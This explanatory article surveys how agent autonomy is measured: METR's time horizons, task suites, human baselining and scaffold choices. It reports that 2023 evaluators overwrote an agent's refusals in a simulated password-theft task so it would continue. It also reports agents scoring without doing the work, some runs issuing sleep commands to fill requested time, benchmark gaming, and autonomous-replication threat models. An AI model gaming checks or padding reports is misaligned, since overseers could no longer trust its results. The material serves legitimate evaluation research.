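# Measuring which tasks AI agents can complete without human help as models and scaffolds improve

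## What is being measured

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can open files, run programs and browse the web, with the result of each action feeding into the next, until it submits its work or runs out of time or money. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure which tasks agents can complete without human help. The best-known effort is by METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. These measurements have practical consequences because many developers of the most capable models have committed to basing their safety precautions on measured capabilities.

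### One task, from instruction to grade

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called munge_data, among others. The task is to write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format for structured records, from one layout to another. The conversion rules are not given, so whoever attempts the task has to infer them from example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes.

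A language model only takes in and puts out text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold or harness, to work with those files. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of permitted actions. The model generates some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to print the first example file. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it on a virtual machine, and adds the command and its output to the prompt. The model then receives the longer prompt and generates the next action. On munge_data, the model might go on to draft a script, get an error message, correct the script and compare its output with the examples.

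A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. It ends when the agent submits something or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the pieces of text that models process. A grading program then scores the agent's work. When the score is a number, Kwa and colleagues convert it to success or failure using a threshold that represents human performance.

A single pass or fail is weak evidence of whether an agent can complete a task. METR (2024) warned in an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities that success can vary a lot between runs of the same agent on the same prompt, even with the randomness of the model's output set to zero. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements.

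A task includes an instruction, the starting state of the machine, and a grading rule. METR also requires it to be one coherent unit of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The kind of long task METR has in mind is debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

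### The boundary belongs to the whole system

What evaluators are after can be written as a probability:

p = P(success | task, model, scaffold, budget, rules on human help)

An agent's autonomy boundary is the line between tasks on which p reaches some stated level without human help, such as 50% or 80%, and tasks on which it falls short. Raising the level from 50% to 80% moves the line towards easier tasks. Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can fall on either side of it. METR examined how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person therefore only partly predicts whether this agent will finish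 it.

People often say what a model can do ("GPT-4 can do this") without giving most of the conditions, which can affect the result. In their 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues put the same release of GPT-4 into two scaffolds. The simple one let the model reason and run commands. The fuller one also let it delegate subtasks to new copies of itself and use a web browser. Their results table doesn't name the agents, but they can be identified by comparing the failures it lists with the agents' descriptions. GPT-4 completed two of twelve tasks with the simple scaffold and four with the fuller one. A pre-release version of GPT-4, in nearly the same full scaffold, completed one.

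These numbers are small and come from a single run per agent and task, and the researchers had developed their browsing tool on one of the two extra tasks or on a component of it, so the results don't establish a doubling. They are consistent, though, with the researchers' own experience that scaffolding and prompting matter a great deal. Kinniment and colleagues stated explicitly that their results describe four particular agents and don't set an upper bound on what the underlying models can do. Someone else could write a better scaffold, build custom tools or fine-tune the model.

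The budget is one of the conditions because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a promising script fails differently from one that submits a wrong script. METR's 2024 protocol set the computing budget for each task to at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need.

A test of what agents can do without human help has to define what counts as help. In the 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues, the overseers generally gave no assistance, but they did step in when an agent refused a task. They would replace a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue from there. In one run, a simulated attempt to steal a student's password by email, the agent refused ten times, on about 6% of its actions. Without the edits, it would have stopped at or near its first refusal. The edits make sense for this study because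 it was meant to measure what the agents were able to do, not what they were inclined to do. Both are legitimate measurements, but they give different answers about which tasks an agent can complete without help.

### How long an agent keeps running

People also use "autonomy" for three properties that do not determine which tasks an agent can complete without human help: how long it runs, how much freedom its users or designers allow it, and how much its code permits.

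METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A two-hour time horizon (at 50%) means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. Because METR reports its results in hours, the most confusion comes from reading the time horizon as the length of time an agent can act on its own, which METR says on its page is wrong. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert on tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions. It can often write a program in one go and has less to look up. MIT Technology Review observed that readers often misinterpreted the chart of these results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

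*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) measures running time itself, by testing whether agents work for as long as they are told to. It took 222 tasks from 18 sources, removed the original time limits, and added an instruction to work for a full N minutes or hours. Each agent got every task three times, with a different N each time. Across the suite, N ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the company's Codex harness, ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. When the requested time for the same task grew sixteenfold, Astra ran about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly ran for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

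Agents that work longer don't necessarily get more done. On nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter. Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, 14 contained an explicit command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. Extra time sometimes helped, as on one computer-use task where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. But on this evidence, one can learn almost nothing about what an agent can do from a report that it "worked for thirty hours."

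AgentTime also shows the effect of changing the scaffold more clearly than the 2023 tests. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Astra from Codex to Claude Code on a subset of tasks, its share of on-time runs fell from 61% to 27%. The model still mattered more than the scaffold, since Fable's timing was poor in both. They ran each combination of agent, task and duration only once, with one wording of the request, so the percentages may shift under other conditions.

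### How much freedom users and code allow

A capable agent can be kept on a short lead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent is able to do. It defines five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with one agent and one request, for a research report:

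- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for a summary or a search.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and carry out parts of the report, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences and direction.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it needs a password, say, or a signature on a consequential step.
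- At level 5 the user is an observer with access to the logs and an emergency off-switch.

The model and its tools stay the same throughout. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from "agency", which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

The distinction affects how to interpret a failed test. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money on its own, and a level 4 agent fails to do so only because it stops to wait for one approval. The level 5 agent would pass a test that forbids all help, and the level 4 agent would fail it. But according to the essay, the two agents pose similar risks if a user can give the approval with a click.

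The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The evaluator runs the agent alone and checks whether it reaches some success threshold T. If it does not, a standby user first grants approvals, then gives advice, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches T. The proposal is a sketch without results, and it is in tension with the essay's own thesis. An agent that reaches T unaided gets level 5, so the rating still depends on capability, meaning how good the agent is at the tasks and how hard they are. The method still looks useful for finding out how much help an agent needs, which a plain pass or fail does not show.

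The remaining sense of autonomy can be assessed from source code without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, by looking for particular settings in the code. One setting, for example, determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at termination, or never. Three researchers rated ten AutoGen applications on five attributes, each with three levels. The last column below gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

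| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | Applications rated most autonomous | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can execute arbitrary code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Developer fixes the order of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
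| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources and avoids the risk of running an unknown agent to study it. Overall agreement was decent, at 0.64. It was lowest on actions, arguably the most useful thing to know about; developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, which a reader of the code may miss. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that code cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only in use.

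An agent whose code lets it run any command may still fail at most tasks. The agents of 2023 could run any shell command they generated, but the best of them completed only four out of twelve tasks.

### From a list of tasks to a scale

Those twelve tasks were an early attempt to find the boundary. Kinniment and colleagues were worried about "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an agent makes money, buys computing power with it, installs copies of itself on new machines and changes strategy when one fails. To see how close agents were to this, they chose tasks they thought were easier, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a language model on rented servers. A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. All four agents found the password. At least one agent completed each of three other tasks, which were making a phone call through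 an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election result. No agent completed the other eight.

These results were enough to conclude that the agents were far from replicating on their own. They could not show how far, because nobody had established how far apart the tasks were in difficulty. If the next model completed six tasks instead of four, it would be unclear whether that was a small step or most of the distance. Recording only a verdict for each task also lost detail. In the password-stealing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions, researched the wrong person of the same name and made a fake login page too crude to fool anyone, but the whole run was recorded as one entry. Kinniment and colleagues said their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, and they suggested looking for tasks on which performance improves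 continuously.

METR's protocol of March 2024 took up that suggestion. It asked for a continuous, "evenly-spaced" metric in place of a single indicator or threshold, so that evaluators could follow a trend and see how much margin remained. It sorted tasks into seven levels by human time, each level covering tasks four times longer than the one before, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours. To score an agent, one averages its success rate within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a number L, and converts L into hours:

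H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's invented examples, a model's success rates at seven task levels are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. They add up to about 3.3, which gives a "horizon" of 1.7 hours. A small improvement at any level changes the score a little, and evaluators can add tasks to a level without changing what the score means.

METR acknowledged in the protocol that human hours are "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model, and that the two top levels held only one or two tasks. It also advised treating the score of another hypothetical agent as misleading, because the agent gets 2.8 hours by completing 20% of the month-long tasks even though it fails 30% of the several-minute ones. A year later Kwa and colleagues dropped the levels and fitted a curve to success rates against human time, which is the current form of the time horizon. The main difficulty now is measuring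 long tasks. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

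## Building the tasks and timing people on them

To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how often an agent completes each task and how long the same task takes a person. Errors in the human times lead to errors in the time horizons. For example, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon should be twice as long too. The high cost of timing people also affects which tasks METR can use.

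### What makes a task usable

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, so that they are fair to people and agents seeing them for the first time. The instructions may be a sentence or a few paragraphs, and can point to files on the machine or pages on the internet. They should not depend on what Kwa and colleagues call context, which is information that experienced employees use but most outside experts lack. For example, someone who maintains a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and may know whether their employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. Much ordinary work depends on this kind of knowledge, which the tasks are designed to leave out.

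A program also has to be able to grade the result, because one evaluation involves about a thousand runs. In METR's suites, code in the task environment scores each run. Answers must therefore come in a form that code can check, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgement.

Each task must be one coherent unit of work because human time serves as a measure of difficulty. Joining many short problems adds to the human time without making the hardest step any harder. METR likewise does not count searching ten million words of text for a few facts as a long task, because many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could each search a portion.

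METR also checked that its tasks were possible by having a person complete each one at least once. If every agent fails a task that no person has completed, the task might be broken. Many of these attempts were made by METR's own staff or under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues did not count them as human baselines.

Many benchmarks consist of questions that their authors picked because current models got them wrong. Using such questions would distort a time horizon by making models look weaker than they are on tasks that take people the same amount of time. Most tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite, instead aim to be realistic, and Kwa and colleagues expect that people with a few years' experience in the field could do most of them. METR finished writing its shortest tasks before running any model on them.

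The tasks still differ from real work in systematic ways. They involve no other agents, their environments rarely change unless the agent acts, and few of them require careful use of a limited resource. Very few can be failed through a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues explain that this was partly to save money, since people would fail such tasks more often and METR would have to pay for more attempts.

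### Keeping the tasks private

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers are less likely to train models on them, whether by accident or on purpose. A model trained on the solution to an eight-hour task may be able to reproduce it without the skills a person would need to solve the task. METR shares a small subset on request. To test open-source models on outside servers, it looks for companies that will not retain the data.

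The contents of the tasks are private, but the topic of each one is public, according to the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*. The post adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which mattered most for the best models of 2025. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but replied that the exponential trend covers six years and also appears in other datasets. The post and the commenter can both be right, since training on a few topics could inflate one model's result but is a poor explanation for growth that began with models from 2019.

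### The first suite

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three sources. Two of these, HCAST and RE-Bench, already existed, and the team wrote the third, SWAA, to fill a gap among the shortest tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Subject | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
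| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine learning research engineering | Restore the performance of a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens |

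Kwa and colleagues needed the short SWAA tasks to measure old models. GPT-3, from 2020, completed none of the HCAST tasks, so HCAST alone could not distinguish it from a model that could do nothing. On SWAA, GPT-3 succeeded 65% of the time and the older GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time. With these scores, Kwa and colleagues could extend the trend back to 2019. However, SWAA tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes, so METR has little data on models whose time horizons fall in between.

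SWAA and HCAST tasks come in families of similar tasks. The tasks in one family, for instance, involve crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families provide less information than 97 unrelated tasks would. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tasks from large families.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

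In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also revised 53 others, changing the human time for 26 of them. METR usually removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring was faulty, or agents could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

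The additional long tasks made the results for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still a wide margin. METR said it was working on more long tasks because the suite had relatively few left that the latest models could not complete.

The new tasks also changed the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Random variation between runs and a change of testing software explain some of the changes in individual estimates, and METR did not use exactly the same models for both trends. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because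 it added them without strict selection criteria. How fast agents appear to improve therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

### How METR times people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hires contractors, called baseliners, who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match people to tasks in their own field, though Kwa and colleagues doubt that the matching is perfect.

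The baseliner works in the same software environment as the agent, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR records the screen and sound and reviews the recordings for cheating. On HCAST tasks, it discards attempts in which the baseliner used forbidden AI tools. The baseliner tries to reach a target score as quickly as possible, and receives one bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners.

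METR then combines the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. For n successful times this is

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three people attempt a task. Two succeed, in 40 and 90 minutes, and the third gives up after two hours. METR would exclude the failed attempt and take the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 60 minutes. An ordinary average of those times would be 65 minutes, and the difference grows quickly when one person is much slower than the rest. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times on a task roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. They also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does.

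The procedure differs for the other two suites. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, which is too much error for a two-second SWAA task, so METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application built for precise timing, three or four times each. On RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so there was no completion time to measure. Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. These baseliners were allowed AI tools, which may have made the pass mark too high.

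The first suite used more than 800 human baselines and 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

If nobody succeeds at a task under the proper conditions, METR estimates the human time. It may base the estimate on how long someone took in an informal test of the task, or on the measured times of similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated times this way for 21 HCAST tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks in the larger suite typically had about four human attempts each, and that 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

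### Contractors and insiders

A contractor who has never seen a project before is slow at first. To measure how slow, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own code repositories to both its maintainers and outside baseliners. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One job, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a baseliner 93 minutes. The range comes from only four comparisons, and in one of them the baseliner's solution still needed changes before METR could have used it.

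The baseliners' times were nevertheless the better guide to what agents could do. The agents performed about as well as those times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. In roughly 30 runs, no agent completed the job with the comments. Like the baseliners, agents start without knowing the project, so the comparison makes some sense, even though the two struggle in different ways. The baseliners often didn't know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

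To interpret time horizons, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A company that wants to know how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over would have to convert the figure by a factor that could be between 5 and 18, or outside that range.

Low context also distorts the times for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time has little to do with how hard the task is, which may help explain a result from Nguyen and Fithian. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models, and found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most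 of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. If reading takes up much of both a five-minute task and a fifteen-minute one, the work itself may differ less than the times do.

### People who failed

Almost half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR leaves these attempts out of its calculation. Kwa and colleagues explain that finding out how people's chance of success rises with the time they spend would take many more attempts per task. They add that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged failures. Since METR rewarded success, a struggling baseliner could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to another task.

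Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail would often have needed more time than those who succeed. If the third person in the example above had carried on and finished in four hours, the task's rating would have been 95 minutes instead of 60. Agents that complete the task would then get credit for a longer one, so METR's method tends to underestimate agents' abilities.

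The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeed. A footnote in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If people stop after 8 hours, the most METR paid them to spend on one task, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours. Both tasks would then be rated at about 4 hours, the geometric mean of those times, and would differ only in their failure rates, 22% for the first and 93% for the second. Without the limit, the ratings would be about 5 hours and 39 hours.

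One could also use people's failures to measure them in the same way as agents. Kwa and colleagues tried this and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although people who had up to eight hours per task should have had a horizon of around eight hours. They think the figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to give up.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* treats the human failures as a true measure of human reliability. It uses METR's data to find the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners, and concludes that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Some of that difference comes from the shape of the curves. On a graph of success against task length, the curves for people and agents both slope downwards. When an agent improves, its curve shifts to the right, and the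 point where it crosses the human curve moves further than the curve itself, especially if the two slopes are similar. The result depends heavily on the slope of the human curve, which the payment scheme is likely to have distorted. Comparing agents with people's actual reliability is reasonable, but it requires baseliners who have a good reason to keep trying.

### Times that nobody measured

Only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured human times. METR estimated the times for the other 26. The first suite had 14 tasks of this length, 6 of them with measured times.

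The first suite may have had no long task for which anyone had measured how long people take to finish. Six of its long tasks had human baselines, and Kwa and colleagues mention six RE-Bench tasks in describing how they timed people. If these are the same six, their eight hours was a limit that METR set in advance, not a measured completion time.

Estimated task times can be badly wrong. The HCAST contributor wrote an easy and a hard version of a task, and found that METR's data listed the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, did not take Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more of the long ones have guessed times. The time horizons of the newest models, which attract the most attention, are therefore based on the weakest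 human data.

Collecting the missing times would be a large project. Four eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take 832 hours, about a third of all the human work behind the first suite. Many of the tasks take longer than eight hours, and many of the attempts would fail.

It may also be getting harder to find people willing to do this work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate METR study of how much AI speeds up programmers. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up. HCAST baselines also restrict AI tools, so METR might end up timing people who have become unusual in their profession or who are out of practice at working without AI.

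### How much the errors matter

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that drops this assumption. It accounts for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task and the guessed times for tasks nobody completed, and carries the resulting uncertainty through to the time horizons and the doubling time.

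The time horizons were sensitive to how human times were handled. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, which fits the expectation that METR's method underestimates agents. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The largest effect came from assuming that METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour time horizon could really be anything from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes.

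The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. The reason is easiest to see for an error that affects all tasks equally. If time horizons grow exponentially, then

log₂ h = a + d / D

where h is the time horizon, d is a model's release date, D is the doubling time and a is a constant. Multiplying every human time by 2.3 multiplies every h by 2.3, which adds log₂ 2.3, or about 1.2, to a. D stays the same. The whole trend line moves up by 1.2 doublings. At the rate that METR measured for models since 2023, that is equivalent to about five months of progress. An error of this size could easily change the answer to whether a particular model has passed an eight-hour threshold, but it would make much less difference to a forecast several years ahead.

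This protection fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that could not be tested with the available data. Stronger baseliners finish sooner, so the long tasks would have ratings that are too low compared with the short ones. Recent models, whose time horizons depend on the long tasks, would then be better than they appear, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

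A rough calculation shows how much the trend could change if faster baseliners worked on the longer tasks. Suppose baseliners on one-minute tasks are typical of METR's contractors, those on 16-hour tasks are twice as fast as typical, and the gap widens steadily in between. There are about 9.9 doublings from one minute to 16 hours. Correcting for the faster baseliners would add one more doubling and make the doubling time about 9% shorter. If the strongest people worked only on the longest tasks, the correction would fall almost entirely on the newest models, and the recent trend would change by more than 9%. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

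## Choosing the scaffold and the budget

After collecting the tasks and human times, an evaluator has to choose the scaffold, which is the software around the model, and set a budget for each run. A bad choice of either makes a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the setup was at fault, so they have to test the setup too.

### From a simple loop to several agents

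METR runs most of its time horizon evaluations in two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct (from "reasoning and acting") is the simpler one. As in the munge_data example, the model reasons, requests one action, sees the result and chooses the next. The loop doesn't require the model to plan ahead or test its work before submitting. The model's only memory is the record of the run, which on a long task can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

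METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes what three other scaffolds add. Triframe makes several extra calls to the model before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated one. On munge_data, one actor might propose drafting the script and another looking at more example files first. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, is a loop much like ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer also optimised its product for its own models.

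In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual scaffold components contribute. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop in which the model works through a command line, and added one component at a time. They used 200 tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch and can run a compiled original to see how it behaves. Of the two models they tested, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in the minimal loop and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1.

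| Addition | Qwen score | DeepSeek score | Input tokens (Qwen / DeepSeek) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8% / +19% |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7% / −10% |
| Subagents for general stages of software work | Lower | Lower | +10% / +52% |
| To-do list | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | +21% / +4% |
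| Written guidance that the agent can load when needed | Higher | Higher, by more than for Qwen | +13% / +3% |
| Compression of the record | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54% / −77% |
| All of these together | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16% / +7% |

Compression saved a lot of tokens but lowered the scores. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and details that the agents needed later. Subagents helped when they studied the original program, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the submission. General subagents, which handled stages such as requirements analysis and architecture design, made the results worse.

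The best additions mostly changed how the agents explored. When the task was to rebuild jq, a program for processing JSON, the agent in the minimal loop ran the original 133 times, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent in the minimal loop explored too little rather than too much. It ran the original only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In the fuller scaffold, it ran the original 45 times and its version passed 75%.

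For tasks that last days, the scaffold has to keep the agent's memory outside the context window. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result. The scaffold reset the main agent's context 47 times, and each time the agent resumed from files that held its current state, its plan and the decisions a person had already made. The agent delegated routine work to a cheaper tier of workers, checked the results, and passed any job that failed twice to a stronger tier. It also raised 25 questions with a person, so it had human help. This was a single project with nothing to compare it to, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the scaffold.

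Adding more agents, or telling them to check their work, doesn't guarantee that they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but nothing the agents did afterwards removed the error. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, they would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The study can't show how often self-checking rescues a run, because every run had failed. But the agents often ignored evidence they had, which suggests using a separate judge to read the evidence and check their work.

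### Tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR does this on a small "dev set" of tasks, where it connects the model, looks at how it behaves, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set and checks those runs for cheating and for signs that the token budget was too small.

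The setup should stay fixed once the test begins, because choosing between setups by their test scores rewards luck. If a team tries ten equally good prompts on a test of 50 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance on every task with each prompt, the best of the ten scores will typically be about 61%. Reporting that score would overstate the agent's success rate by about 11 points, since the winning prompt's expected score on 50 new tasks is still 50%. Evaluators also shouldn't split a family of similar tasks between the tuning and test sets, because they would then be tuning on something close to the test.

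Test material can also get into the scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many models through the same benchmarks under shared conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had to discard their results for one customer-service scaffold, which included worked examples for the model to imitate. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), those examples overlapped with the benchmark's test set. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only by analysing the logs after they had paid for the runs.

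Any scaffold designed for a particular benchmark has a milder version of this problem. The most useful subagents in the table above were designed for tasks like those in ProgramBench and tested on it, so they might not help with other kinds of work.

Too little tuning has the opposite effect, often because of simple technical faults. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Kapoor and colleagues found that software they used to connect models to scaffolds didn't at first support GPT-5's reasoning, and that several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent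 had written. Someone who saw only the scores would count all of these as failures of the model.

Evaluators also need to put similar effort into each model. If they spend a week fixing one model's failures and an hour on another's, part of the difference in scores will come from the extra work.

### When the scaffold matters

In 2023, Davidson and co-authors proposed measuring a scaffold's contribution to an agent's ability as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the scaffold. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 30% to 40%, and a similar model trained with five times the compute scores 40% without it, the gain is five. This figure holds only for the model and tasks it was measured on, and later comparisons have found that a scaffold's effect varies a great deal with both. *The Horizon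 Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the main open problems in measuring agents.

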